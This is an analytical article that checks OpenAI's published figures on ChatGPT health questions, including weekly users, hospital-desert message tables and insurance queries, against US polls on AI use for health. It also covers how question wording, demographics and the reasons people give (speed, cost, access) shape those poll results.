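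But they may use ChatGPT for everything at those times. An earlier OpenAI study, which *It's About Time* summarizes, sampled 1.1 million ChatGPT messages and found that the share unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% within a year. People with jobs presumably do much of their non-work chatting after work. Health chats should therefore be compared with the same users' chats about other subjects in the same weeks. If 70% of those also fall outside clinic hours, health is no different from other subjects, but a share of only 55% would mean that health questions are concentrated in the hours when clinics are closed. OpenAI has the records to make this comparison but published only the health figure.

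Microsoft's logs of its chatbot Copilot come closer to such a comparison. On phones, health was the most common subject at every hour of the day between January and September 2025. On desktop computers, work became the top subject between 8am and 5pm, the hours OpenAI chose for its clinics. These are rankings, so health could take up a larger share of chats at night without its rank changing. In the Rutgers panel's chats, health's share was largest shortly before dawn.

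Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest several explanations for the evening rise in emotional questions on Copilot. One is that people may ask a chatbot then because professionals are harder to reach. The others are unrelated to clinics being closed. People may have more time to think about themselves in the evening, and earlier research found that bad moods build up over the day and peak then.

Comparing Saturday mornings with weekday mornings would help tell them apart, since people are awake at both times but most doctors' offices are open only on weekdays. People also have more free time on Saturdays, so this test too would need a comparison with chats about other subjects.

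### The hospital-desert tables

OpenAI's report has two tables of healthcare messages from hospital deserts, which are places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. One gives the number of messages from each state in "a sample month". The other gives a percentage for each state, and OpenAI wrote that Wyoming ranked first "in share of all these desert messages" with 4.15%.

That description can't be right. The state counts add up to 555,066. Wyoming's 3,308 messages are 0.6% of that total, and Oregon's 54,660 are nearly 10%. The published percentages also add up to only about 46%, when shares of a single total should add up to 100%.

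Each percentage is most likely a share of the state's own healthcare messages. In Wyoming, for example, 4.15% of healthcare messages would come from hospital deserts. One way to test this is to divide the number of messages from a state's hospital deserts by its percentage, which should give the total number of healthcare messages from that state.

| State | Desert messages | Actual share of all desert messages | OpenAI's percentage | Implied healthcare messages, whole state |
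|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 3,308 | 0.6% | 4.15% | 80,000 |
| Oregon | 54,660 | 9.8% | 3.40% | 1.6 million |
| Texas | 43,337 | 7.8% | 0.34% | 12.7 million |
| California | 31,974 | 5.8% | 0.16% | 20 million |

The results look sensible because the four largest totals belong to California, Texas, New York and Florida, the four most populous states, and the smallest belongs to Wyoming, the least populous. OpenAI wrote in the next sentence that Wyoming has the highest "rate" of messages from hospital deserts, which is correct on this reading.

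Other readings of the percentages are much less plausible. If they were the share of all messages from a state's deserts that are about healthcare, people in Wyoming's deserts would be 26 times as interested in health as people in California's. If they were shares of all ChatGPT messages from the state, on any subject, the whole country would have sent only about 125 million messages in the sample period, but Americans were already sending 330 million prompts a day in July 2025.

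The state counts for a month also add up to less than OpenAI's four-week average of more than 580,000 a week. Either the table covers one week, or the 580,000 is a four-week total.

The implied state totals help to decide whether the figures cover a week or a month. They add up to about 125 million healthcare messages, leaving out New Jersey, Connecticut and Washington, D.C., for which OpenAI's percentage is zero. At 330 million prompts a day, Americans send about 2.3 billion a week. If the 125 million messages were sent in one week, 5.4% of American prompts are about healthcare, which is close to OpenAI's worldwide figure of "more than 5%". If they were sent over a month, the share is only about 1.3%. The number of prompts has probably grown since July 2025, which would lower both shares, but a week would still fit much better. The "sample month" was probably a sample week, and one that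 fell slightly below the four-week average.

A later statement from inside OpenAI is consistent with this. In an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Chengpeng Mou, the company's head of business finance, gave the number as about 600,000 a week. Mou may have been repeating the January report, but applied the 600,000 to people living in hospital deserts, so OpenAI's separate figures for rural communities and hospital deserts are almost certainly the same count.

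On the weekly reading, hospital deserts account for about 0.4% of American healthcare messages. OpenAI presented the number of these messages as a sign that ChatGPT fills gaps in access to care. It would be better evidence alongside the number of users living in those places, which would show whether they ask about health more than other people do. A state's percentage depends mainly on how many of its people live far from a hospital. New Jersey's percentage in the table is zero, most likely because it has no hospital deserts rather than because its residents don't ask about their health.

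The 125 million weekly health messages from the United States can also be used to check the "billions". In July 2025, 13% of ChatGPT's prompts came from the United States. If Americans ask about health as often as everyone else, the 125 million correspond to about 950 million messages a week worldwide, close to the 875 million calculated from the total volume. If the worldwide figure were two billion, the American share of health messages would be only about 6%. OpenAI says its user numbers have grown fastest in Africa and Asia, so the American share has probably fallen, but it is unlikely to have halved by the end of 2025. This makes it more likely that OpenAI's "billions" either include ChatGPT's replies or loosely describe something over one billion.

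### Messages about health insurance

OpenAI gave three slightly different figures for weekly messages about health insurance: "nearly 2 million", 1.6 to 1.9 million, and more than 1.5 million to nearly 2 million. All three could describe a count that varied from week to week. Axios called the messages questions, though one question about a rejected claim might take a dozen messages. The report doesn't make clear whether the count is worldwide, but Mou's post lists it among figures from American data.

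The 1.6 to 1.9 million messages are 1.3% to 1.5% of the 125 million healthcare messages Americans send each week. Tolmachev and colleagues report a larger share for Copilot, where 5.8% of health questions were about finding care, insurance or benefits. Most of the difference probably comes from this wider category. Of the Copilot conversations about access to care, 43% were about finding a nearby doctor or clinic and only about 7% were about understanding insurance coverage, although the study also had a separate category for insurance and billing. Microsoft's sample is also mostly from outside the United States, and it counts conversations, while OpenAI counts messages.

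OpenAI doesn't date the insurance count. If it comes from late 2025, like the desert count, it covers the season when many Americans choose insurance for the following year, and the number may be lower in spring.

### Did the share asking about health rise?

The rise from 230 million to 300 million that Fierce Healthcare reported is 30%, but ChatGPT as a whole also grew between January and July 2026. Whether its users became more likely to ask about health depends on how many users it had at each date.

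ChatGPT probably had about 1 billion weekly users in late July. The Next Web described it as close to that number on July 29, six days after OpenAI published the 300 million figure. Two days later, OpenAI announced that its models had reached more than 1 billion active users, as CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports. That number may include people who use other OpenAI products, and the announcement did not call it weekly. But OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, a post about advertising, gives more than 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT itself. With a total of 1 billion, the 300 million people asking about health were 30% of weekly users.

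The share of ChatGPT's users who asked about health in January depends on which user total is used. With the official 800 million, the share was 29%, and the rise to 30% is too small to be meaningful because all the numbers are rounded minimums. With 900 million, which The Information's report makes more likely, the share was about 26% and then rose by a little over four percentage points. The number of people asking about health grew by 30%, while the user base grew by 25% in the first case and 11% in the second.

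The second case also fits better with ChatGPT's known growth. ChatGPT went from 900 million weekly users in late February to about 1 billion in late July, or roughly 2% a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in February that it was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC report cited by The Decoder. At that rate, it would have grown from 800 million weekly users in January to about 1.4 billion by July. The number of people asking about health probably grew faster than 2% a month, unless the 230 million figure was already well out of date in January.

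So the share probably rose, by between one and five percentage points. That could have happened without people becoming more willing to ask a chatbot about their health, because OpenAI counts anyone who asks at least once in a week, and people who send more messages are more likely to be counted. If a quarter of users ask about health in a given week and everyone then sends 24% more messages on the same mix of subjects, the share rises to 30%. This calculation assumes that health messages are scattered at random among the others. They actually come in clusters, when someone is ill or waiting for a test result, so reaching 30% would take a larger increase in messages. But in OpenAI's sample of newer accounts, messages per person rose by 50% over six months, and the number of different tasks that people had tried doubled.

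The health count and the total may also cover different groups of people. For its June study of adoption, OpenAI defined active users as those who had sent a message in the previous seven days, and left out anyone under 18. It hasn't said whether the 230 million, the 300 million or the 1 billion include teenagers. If the totals include them and the health counts do not, the true share of adults asking about health is higher than 30%. If OpenAI changed its rule for whom to count between January and July, the share would also change, even if people's habits stayed the same.

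## How many people say they use AI for health

Polls ask people directly whether they use AI for health, whereas OpenAI infers what people ask from its own records. Most polls between October 2025 and June 2026 found that a fifth to a third of American adults use AI for health information or advice. None of them measured how many people ask ChatGPT about health in a given week, which is what OpenAI counts, so comparing them with the 230 million requires assumptions.

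Four research organizations ran probability-based surveys, which invite people picked at random. Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with aging and healthcare costs, found that 25% of adults had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). NORC, at the University of Chicago, had found 27% a few weeks earlier (Burke-Garcia, *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*, 2025).

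Pew Research Center asked people about using AI for health in October 2025 for *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, in February 2026 for *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, and in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). KFF (2026), a health policy organization, published a poll in March about use in the past year, and KFF (2026) published another in June about how often people use AI for health.

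Three companies ran their own surveys: Rock Health, YouGov and Verasight. Rock Health, which invests in digital health and advises the industry, published its results in *The tortoise and the hare of care*. Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* covers the earliest survey in the table.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | What the pollster asked about | Period | Result |
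|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 25–30, 2025 | 490 adults (half of a larger survey) | How often people used an AI tool for health information | Past year | 52% at least once |
| NORC, October 9–13, 2025 | 1,096, random panel | Using AI to get health information | Ever | 27% |
| Pew, October 20–26, 2025 | 5,111, random panel | How often people get health information from chatbots | None | 22% at least sometimes |
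| Gallup, October 27–December 22, 2025 | 5,660, random panel, web or mail | Using an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | Unclear | 25% |
| Rock Health, December 1–23, 2025 | 8,000, online, matched to the census | Using a chatbot for any of four kinds of health information | Ever | 32% |
| Pew, February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119, random panel | Using chatbots to get medical advice | "Ever use" | 20% |
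| KFF, February 24–March 2, 2026 | 1,343, random panel plus prepaid cell phones | Seeking physical or mental health information or advice from AI | Past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 7–31, 2026 | 2,480, random addresses plus prepaid cell phones | How often people use AI for health information and advice | At least monthly | 29% |
| Pew, June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488, random panel | Using chatbots for any of eight health reasons | "Ever use" | 34% |
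| YouGov, July 15–17, 2026 | 2,494, online panel | Where people turned first for health information | Past three months | 8% to AI |

### How the question changes the answer

Pew's surveys best show how the question affects the result, because Pew drew all three samples from the same panel within nine months. In February, 20% of adults said they use chatbots to get medical advice. In June, 34% said they use them for at least one of eight health reasons. Use was growing, but it is unlikely to have grown by two thirds in four months.

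Most of the difference must come from Pew's list of eight reasons, which includes understanding lab results, learning more about a doctor's diagnosis, and getting health information quickly. Someone who pastes a cholesterol result into ChatGPT may not think of it as seeking medical advice, but will probably say yes to the item about lab results. No single reason reached 34%. The most common, getting information quickly, applied to 28% of adults, and figuring out the cause of symptoms applied to 25%. Rock Health also used a list, with four kinds of information, including a catch-all for other health and wellness topics.

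In February Pew asked about diet and fitness separately, and 20% said they use chatbots for those too. Pew's chart doesn't show how much the two groups overlap, so the share using chatbots for at least one could be from 20% to 40%. OpenAI's "health and wellness" presumably includes both.

In October, Pew asked adults how often they get health information from chatbots. Only 7% said often or extremely often, and 22% said at least sometimes. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* adds that 59% said never, which leaves about 41% who do so at least rarely, if everyone answered. A journalist could correctly report 7%, 22% or 41%, depending on how often someone must do this to count as a user. The 41% is higher than Pew's result eight months later, presumably because "rarely" includes people who tried it once or twice and wouldn't say they use chatbots for health.

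Pew's chart for its February figure shows that 20% of all US adults get medical advice from chatbots. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, that is about 41% of chatbot users. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) gave the figure as 20% of chatbot users, which would be only about 10% of adults.

Asking about a longer period should also produce a higher number, but KFF's two polls found similar shares. In March, 32% of adults said they had used AI for health in the past year, and in May, 29% said they do so at least monthly. Taken literally, this would mean that about nine in ten of the people who used AI for health in the past year do so every month. But the May poll grouped people who answered "occasionally" with those who answered "never". Some of the occasional users must have asked something within the past year, so the yearly share was probably above 32% by May. Each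 result also has a margin of error of three percentage points.

Verasight's 52% is higher than the figures from the other polls, even though it is the oldest. This is probably because Verasight offered "once or twice" as an answer, which includes people who would say no to a plain yes-or-no question. In its poll, 21% of respondents had used AI for health only once or twice in the year, and 31% had done so at least about once a month. The 31% is close to what KFF found eleven months later.

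Verasight also tested whether the name of the technology matters. It asked a random half of its respondents about "an artificial intelligence tool" and the other half about "a large language model", giving both groups the same three examples, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* reports that 49% of the second group had used one in the past year. The three-point difference between the groups is well within the margin of error, so the choice of term seems to matter much less than the choice of answers.

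YouGov's 8% is the lowest result because it covers only people who turned to AI first. Someone who searched Google about a rash and then asked ChatGPT counts under search engines, which 24% named. In the same survey, 18% had used AI to understand symptoms in the previous three months. That 18% is probably a share of all adults, which would put total use of AI for health at 18% or more. YouGov describes it as a share of those who use AI for health, but 18% would be oddly low for the most common use among them.

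### AI answers in search results

Google and other search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results. Counting people who read these summaries can greatly raise a poll's figure for AI use, because far more people look for health information with a search engine than with a chatbot. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information or advice in the past year. KFF listed search engines and AI tools separately, and noted that many people may be getting AI-generated health information without looking for it.

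Gallup's figure includes some people who read AI summaries in search results. Among people who had recently used AI for health, 61% had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% had used AI built into web search, so as many as 39% may never have used a chatbot. Yet Gallup's 25% is lower than KFF's 32%, so including search summaries can't have raised it much. Many people who read a search summary probably don't think of it as using an AI tool.

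### Who answers the polls

Not everyone selected at random for a survey takes part. Kikuchi and colleagues give the figures for Pew's June survey. Of the people Pew originally invited, 12% answered the recruitment survey. About three quarters of those Pew then asked to join the panel agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active in June. Of the active members Pew selected for this survey, 86% responded. Multiplying these shares gives a response rate of about 3%.

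Pew corrects for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, based on age, education, ethnicity, internet use and several other traits. This works if people who join panels resemble others with the same traits. But people who enjoy answering questions on a screen may also be more willing than others to type questions into a chatbot, and weighting would only partly remove that difference.

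The random surveys also reach people an online poll misses. Gallup mailed a paper questionnaire to people without regular internet access, Pew interviewed 126 people by phone, and KFF called or texted randomly generated prepaid cell phone numbers. Rock Health's respondents all answered in English on their own computer, phone or tablet. It matched them to the census by gender, age, region, ethnicity and income, but they were still less likely than other Americans to stay offline. This and Rock Health's list of four uses may partly explain why it found 32% when NORC and Gallup had found 25% to 27% at about the same time.

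### How fast use has grown

Some of the difference between the polls is due to real growth in use. KFF found that 17% of adults used AI chatbots for health at least once a month in June 2024 and 29% did in May 2026, an increase of 12 points in 23 months. At that pace, the share would rise by about three points in the six months between Gallup's survey and KFF's second one, which is most of the gap between their results. Rock Health recorded a faster rise, from 16% to 32% within a year.

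NORC repeated its survey after a year. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use rose most among adults aged 45 and older and among first-time users. In 2025, nearly three in ten adults aged 45 and older had told NORC that they might use AI for health information in the future, and some of them evidently went on to use it.

### OpenAI's "three in five"

OpenAI's own survey gave a much higher number. The company wrote in its January report that three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the past three months. That would be about 160 million people. In the report, OpenAI doesn't describe the sample, the dates or the wording of the question.

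Axios described a survey of ChatGPT users carried out with Knit, an AI-powered research tool. TechRadar reported that OpenAI had surveyed 1,042 US adults who had used AI for healthcare in the past three months. Because all of them had used AI for healthcare, they can't be the whole sample behind the "three in five" figure. If OpenAI found them by screening a larger group, and three in five passed, that group had about 1,740 people.

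If Axios is right that OpenAI screened ChatGPT users, its figure means that three in five *ChatGPT users* had recently used AI for health. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT. Three fifths of 44% is 26%, almost the same as Gallup's and NORC's results.

OpenAI's figure, read literally, is hard to reconcile with the other polls. Only 49% of adults told Pew that they use chatbots for any purpose, so the share using them for health can't be 60%. Gallup defined AI more broadly and found that about 70% of adults had used it. For OpenAI's figure to be right, six in seven of those people would have had to use it for health within three months, but by Gallup's figures a little over one in three had.

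A survey of the general public could still produce a number like OpenAI's if it recruited from an opt-in online panel and offered a long list of uses. Verasight got a figure above half when it asked about a period of a year. But the simplest explanation is that "US adults" in OpenAI's report means American adults who already use ChatGPT or other AI. Polls limited to AI users are common. For example, Sacred Heart University (2025) surveyed only people who had used generative AI in the past 12 months, as it discloses on its methodology page. Two thirds of them used it at least a few times a week.

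OpenAI later repeated the claim about US adults in *Keeping patients first*, but said "in recent months" instead of specifying three months. Judging the figure requires knowing how OpenAI or Knit found the respondents, whether they weighted the answers, and whether AI summaries in search results counted.

### Age, income, education and ethnicity

Pew's June survey has the most detailed breakdown. The shares below are of adults who use chatbots for at least one of the eight reasons.

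| Trait | Share who use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 44%; 30–49: 40%; 50–64: 32%; 65 and older: 17% |
| Education | College degree: 44%; some college: 34%; high school or less: 23% |
| Family income | Upper: 48%; middle: 33%; lower: 28% |
| Ethnicity | Asian: 56%; Hispanic: 39%; Black: 35%; White: 29% |

Every poll that gives results by age finds less use among older people, but the largest drop comes at different ages. In Pew's June survey it comes at 65. In Rock Health's it comes earlier, between Millennials (48%) and Gen X (25%), with Gen Z at 45% and Baby Boomers at 12%. KFF's May poll likewise found that AI use for health was common up to age 49, while the youngest adults relied more on social media. The gap is wider for mental health. In KFF's March poll, 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for mental health information, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and older.

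People aged 50 to 64 may be catching up with adults under 30 in using chatbots for health. In October 2025, Pew found that 32% of adults under 30 and 16% of those aged 50 to 64 got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports shares of 27% and 17% for medical advice in February. On a third question in June, the shares were 44% and 32%. Because the questions differ, this is weak evidence, but it fits NORC's finding that use rose most among people aged 45 and older.

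Polls differ on whether use of AI for health varies with income and education. Pew found large gaps in June, and NORC found that people with more education and income were more likely to have tried it. Rock Health found no meaningful difference by either trait. The summary of KFF's May report describes AI use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education, but the text below it gives about three in ten across all income and education groups.

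Rock Health's recruiting method may explain part of the disagreement. An online survey leaves out people who are rarely online, and they tend to have less money and less schooling. People with low incomes who do answer are probably more comfortable with technology than those who don't. Rock Health also didn't match its sample by education. Pew and NORC are therefore the better guides, and their results suggest that well-off people start using AI for health first, at least in the United States.

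People without insurance usually have lower incomes, yet they use chatbots more. Pew found in October that uninsured adults were more likely than insured adults to get health information from chatbots, even after it accounted for age and income. KFF found no difference by insurance in the use of AI for physical health, but 30% of uninsured adults had used it for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults.

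White adults generally report the least use of any ethnic group. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Asian adults reported use, but that figure has a margin of error of about six points and applies mainly to English speakers. The six-point difference between Black and White adults in that survey is small enough to be chance, while the ten-point difference between Hispanic and White adults is too large to be chance.

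Part of the ethnic gap reflects age, since minority populations in the United States are younger. In Rock Health's survey, 41% of people from ethnic minorities had used a chatbot for health information, compared with 27% of White people. The odds of having used one (users divided by non-users) were nearly 90% higher for minorities, but only about 33% higher after Rock Health adjusted for age, income, education, insurance and health. In March, KFF found no ethnic difference in use for physical health, but 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 12% of White adults.

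### Can the polls and the 230 million both be right?

OpenAI hasn't published how many of the 230 million people are American. The closest published figure is the US share of ChatGPT's prompts, which was 13% in July 2025. If Americans also made up 13% of ChatGPT's users in January, and were as likely as other users to ask about health, about 30 million of them asked about it each week. That would equal about 11% of US adults, although some of the 30 million may be teenagers.

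Another estimate starts from Pew's 44%, which is about 117 million American adults who use ChatGPT. If all of them used it in a given week and one in four asked about health, as OpenAI reported for the world, that would be about 29 million people. Many people who use ChatGPT don't open it every week, so the true number is probably lower, unless Americans ask about health more than others do.

Rock Health's survey allows an estimate that doesn't depend on OpenAI's health counts. In December 2025, 23% of its respondents had used ChatGPT for health information, and 64% of those who had used any chatbot for this said they did so at least weekly. If ChatGPT users ask as often as that larger group, about 15% of adults, or 39 million people, ask ChatGPT about health every week.

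This estimate is probably too high, because people seem to overstate how often they ask. According to EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*, 19% of the AI users in Rock Health's survey said they ask about health daily, which is 30% of those who ask at least weekly. OpenAI's daily and weekly counts imply that at most about 7% of the people who ask in a week ask every day. Americans may ask more often than people elsewhere, and some spread their questions over several chatbots, but these factors seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

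Gallup's survey provides the tightest comparison. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) converts the 25% into more than 66 million people. Gallup's published text doesn't attach a period to the 25%, but the follow-up questions cover the past 30 days, and PBS reported the figure as use in that period. If 61% of the 66 million used a general chatbot, that makes 40 million people. (It is a coincidence that OpenAI's worldwide daily count is also 40 million.)

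| Estimate for the United States | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's count, weekly | 13% of 230 million | 30 million |
| ChatGPT's users according to Pew, weekly | A quarter of 117 million | Up to 29 million |
| Rock Health, ChatGPT, weekly | 64% of 23% of adults | 39 million |
| Gallup, general chatbots, probably in 30 days | 61% of 66 million | 40 million |
| Gallup, any AI, probably in 30 days | 25% of adults | 66 million |

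All of this is compatible with OpenAI's figure, since 30 million people in a week is fewer than 40 million in a month. But for both to be true, three quarters of the people who ask a chatbot about health in a month would have to ask ChatGPT in any given week, and OpenAI's own counts suggest that most people don't ask that often.

Several things could make OpenAI's figure match the polls less closely. Fewer than 13% of ChatGPT's users may be American, since people in the United States may send more prompts each than people elsewhere. OpenAI may also count prompts about recipes or homework that users wouldn't report to a pollster as seeking health information. And polls can miss people who asked a single question about a headache and had forgotten it three weeks later.

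Gallup's total may be too low. Fourteen percent of the recent users said that information or advice from AI had led them not to see a provider, and both Gallup and West Health project this to about 14 million adults. But 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. A total of 14 million would require about 100 million recent users, or 38% of adults, which is more than the 25% who said they had used AI for health at all. Neither organization explains the difference. One possible explanation is that more people reported using AI for health when asked later, more specific questions than when asked the general one, as happened in Pew's surveys.

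The polls would be inconsistent with OpenAI's figure only if Americans made up a much larger share of the 230 million. If that share were above about 17%, more Americans would be asking ChatGPT about health in a week than Gallup found using any general chatbot for health, and Gallup's figure probably covers a month. If it were above 29%, the number would exceed Gallup's total for Americans using any kind of AI for health.

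The polls can show that 230 million is not absurdly high, but they can't confirm it. If classification errors had doubled OpenAI's count, the real American number would be around 15 million a week, which would also be consistent with all of the polls.

The July figure of more than 300 million is easier to reconcile with the survey data. Thirteen percent of 300 million is 39 million people, while KFF's 29% in May comes to about 77 million adults who use some form of AI for health at least monthly.

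### The people outside the United States

The polls above cover only American adults, but on these estimates about 200 million of the 230 million people live in other countries. American habits therefore have little effect on the total. Suppose ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in January, 117 million of them American. If half of the Americans asked about health in a week, 22% of users elsewhere would also have to ask for the total to reach 230 million. If no Americans asked, 29% of users elsewhere would have to.

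People outside the United States also ask AI about health. Most of the health conversations in Microsoft's Copilot sample came from other countries, but the sample doesn't show what share of people in any of them ask.

The American results are a poor guide to the rest of the world because they support opposite predictions. Younger adults use AI for health more, which would suggest heavy use in countries with young populations, including many in Africa and Asia, where OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing fastest. But Pew also found more use among people with higher incomes and more education, which would suggest lighter use in poorer countries. A shortage of doctors might raise use there, and slow or expensive internet access might lower it. A poll in India or Brazil that asked people whether they had used ChatGPT for health in the past week would test OpenAI's figure better than another survey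 of Americans.

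## What people ask, why, and whether they still see a doctor

OpenAI hasn't said what the 230 million people asked about. "Health and wellness" could cover a meal plan, a lump under the arm or a rejected insurance claim, and only some of those questions call for medical advice. Several American pollsters have asked people what they use AI for, and the answers give a rough idea of the mix in the United States.

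### What people ask about

Gallup covered the widest range of subjects. Raynes and Maese report that among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise and 58% about physical symptoms. Fewer had asked about medication side effects (46%), test results and other medical information (44%), or a diagnosis or condition (38%). West Health adds that 24% had asked about mental health or emotional concerns.

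These percentages look much higher than those from KFF and Pew, mainly because they are shares of recent users, while KFF and Pew usually report shares of all adults. *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, a page on West Health and Gallup's joint results site, also gives Gallup's results for all adults. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports the results of OpenAI's own survey, which covered only people who had used AI for their health in the past three months.

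| Subject | Gallup, recent users | Gallup, all adults | KFF, all adults | Pew, all adults | OpenAI, recent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 59% | 24% | – | – | – |
| Symptoms | 58% | 23% | 27% | 25% | 55% |
| Medication side effects | 46% | 18% | – | – | – |
| Test results | 44% | 18% | 19% | 20% | – |
| A diagnosis or condition | 38% | 15% | – | 22% | – |
| Treatment options | – | – | 19% | 22% | 44% |
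| Whether to see a doctor | – | – | 16% | 15% | – |
| Mental health | 24% | 10% | 16% | – | – |

The three pollsters' results agree closely when calculated as shares of all adults. About a quarter of adults ask AI about symptoms, and about a fifth ask about test results. The categories don't match exactly, because KFF combined symptoms with general information about conditions, and test results with diagnoses.

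The agreement is a little odd, since Gallup asked about the past 30 days, KFF about the past year, and Pew about what people "ever" do. Most people who ask about symptoms may do so every month, but it seems more likely that people answer from a general sense of their habits and pay little attention to the time period in the question. YouGov asked about the past three months and got lower shares, with 18% for symptoms, 12% for side effects and 11% for test results.

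The share of people who use chatbots to try to find the cause of symptoms depends heavily on which group is counted. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) puts it at 50% of chatbot users, which is equivalent to 25% of all adults and about 74% of people who use chatbots for any of Pew's eight health reasons.

None of these pollsters published a figure for insurance. OpenAI's message counts suggest that it is a very small part of what Americans ask.

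Emotional support is the hardest subject to measure. In KFF's poll, 11% of adults had asked AI for coping skills or similar advice in the past year, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion. But someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce may not think of this as seeking health information, and so may say no when a pollster asks. That could be one reason emotional support makes up a larger share of the chats Rutgers University collected than Gallup's 24% would suggest, given how many other subjects those same people ask about.

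### How much of this is medical advice

Medical advice in the strict sense tells a particular person what may be wrong with them or what they should do about it. Explaining the word "benign" or writing a training plan for a healthy runner isn't medical advice. The survey items that fit best are finding the cause of symptoms, which 25% of adults do according to Kikuchi and colleagues, and deciding whether to see a doctor, which 15% do. Comparing treatments is borderline, because a person may be choosing between two drugs or just reading about them. When Pew asked about "medical advice" in February, 20% said yes.

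So between 15% and 25% of American adults use AI for medical advice, and they are probably a majority of those who use it for health. Requests for medical advice could still be a minority of health questions, because the polls counted people rather than questions. In Microsoft's study of Copilot, only about one in five health conversations concerned the user's own symptoms, test results or condition.

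OpenAI's figure covers a single week, so it probably includes many people who asked only about diet, exercise or general facts that week. Even over 30 days, 42% of the recent users Gallup surveyed hadn't asked about symptoms.

### Speed, privacy, cost and the lack of a doctor

Most people say they ask AI because it is quick. Gallup let people choose any number of reasons, while KFF asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The table shows Gallup's results for recent users, as West Health published them, and the share of KFF's past-year users who called each reason major.

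| Reason | Gallup, any reason | KFF, major reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | 71% | 65% |
| Additional information | 71% | – |
| Curiosity about what AI would say | 67% | – |
| Research before seeing a doctor | 59% | 41% |
| Research after seeing a doctor | 56% | – |
| Help outside business hours | 42% | – |
| Privacy (KFF) or embarrassment (Gallup) | 18% | 36% |
| Test results came before a talk with the doctor | – | 28% |
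| Didn't want to pay for a visit | 27% | – |
| Couldn't afford a visit | 14% | 19% |
| Felt dismissed by a provider in the past | 21% | – |
| No time to make an appointment | 21% | – |
| No provider or no appointment available | 16% | 18% |

KFF's result for privacy is twice Gallup's, even though KFF's test of a "major reason" is stricter. This is probably because KFF asked whether people felt more comfortable looking things up privately, which is easier to agree with than Gallup's question about having been too embarrassed to talk to a person. Pew's wording was somewhere between the two. It found that 18% of all adults, or about half of its chatbot health users, use chatbots for information "you are uncomfortable talking about".

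Younger users are more likely to cite cost and access as reasons for asking AI about health, and lower-income users are more likely to cite cost. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and older. For the cost of a visit, the shares were 29% and 12%. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% named cost. Gallup found that 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

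KFF interviewed only 458 people who had used AI for health, so its figures for young people and poor people are based on small groups. A gap as wide as 38% to 6% is very unlikely to be due to chance, though either number could be off by several percentage points.

Younger users are also more likely to look things up before seeing a doctor. In Gallup's survey, 69% of recent users under 30 had done this, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and older.

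### Is ChatGPT mostly helping people the health system has failed?

In its January report, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as help for people whom the American healthcare system serves badly. It called the system "a long-standing and worsening pain point", cited its own finding that three in five Americans think the system is broken, and described ChatGPT as "an important ally". One of its examples is Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer refused to pay for a treatment his clinician had recommended. Kaplan used ChatGPT to find studies and write a review of them to support his appeal, and he won approval through arbitration.

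Some people are certainly in a position like Kaplan's. If 32% of adults used AI for health in the past year, and 19% of them did so largely because they couldn't afford a visit, then that group makes up 6% of all adults, or about 16 million people. A similar number used it largely because they had no provider or couldn't get an appointment, and the two groups probably overlap.

But most users called neither problem a major reason (between 63% and 81%, depending on how many called both a major reason). More of Gallup's recent users were curious about what AI would say than gave any reason related to cost or access, and 56% did research after seeing a doctor.

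One person may give several reasons, so the percentages can't be added up. West Health groups wanting help outside business hours with the barriers to access. If that counts as a barrier, at least 42% of recent users faced a barrier of cost, access or quality, and the true share could be much higher. Without it, the minimum is 27%, the share who didn't want to pay. Even that group includes people who could have paid but preferred a free answer. Whether a question at 9pm reflects a failure of the health system is a matter of opinion, since someone with a mild rash may never have expected a doctor to be available then.

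Use by income also counts against OpenAI's account. If people turned to chatbots mainly because they couldn't get care, use should be highest among the poor. Pew found the opposite in June, and in May KFF found little difference by income. The higher use among uninsured people supports OpenAI's account, but Pew calls the difference modest.

People use social media this way too. In KFF's May poll, 17% of people who used social media for health said a major reason was not having a provider or the cost of seeing one, and KFF notes that this is close to the results for AI. People who can't get care seem to use whatever is free. OpenAI's account therefore fits a minority of users, perhaps a fifth to two fifths, and the young and the poor among them best. Most of the others use ChatGPT as they might use a search engine.

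Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at the University of California San Diego Health, made the same comparison when speaking to the Associated Press, calling AI tools "a better entry portal into web search" (Swenson and Sanders, 2026, *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*).

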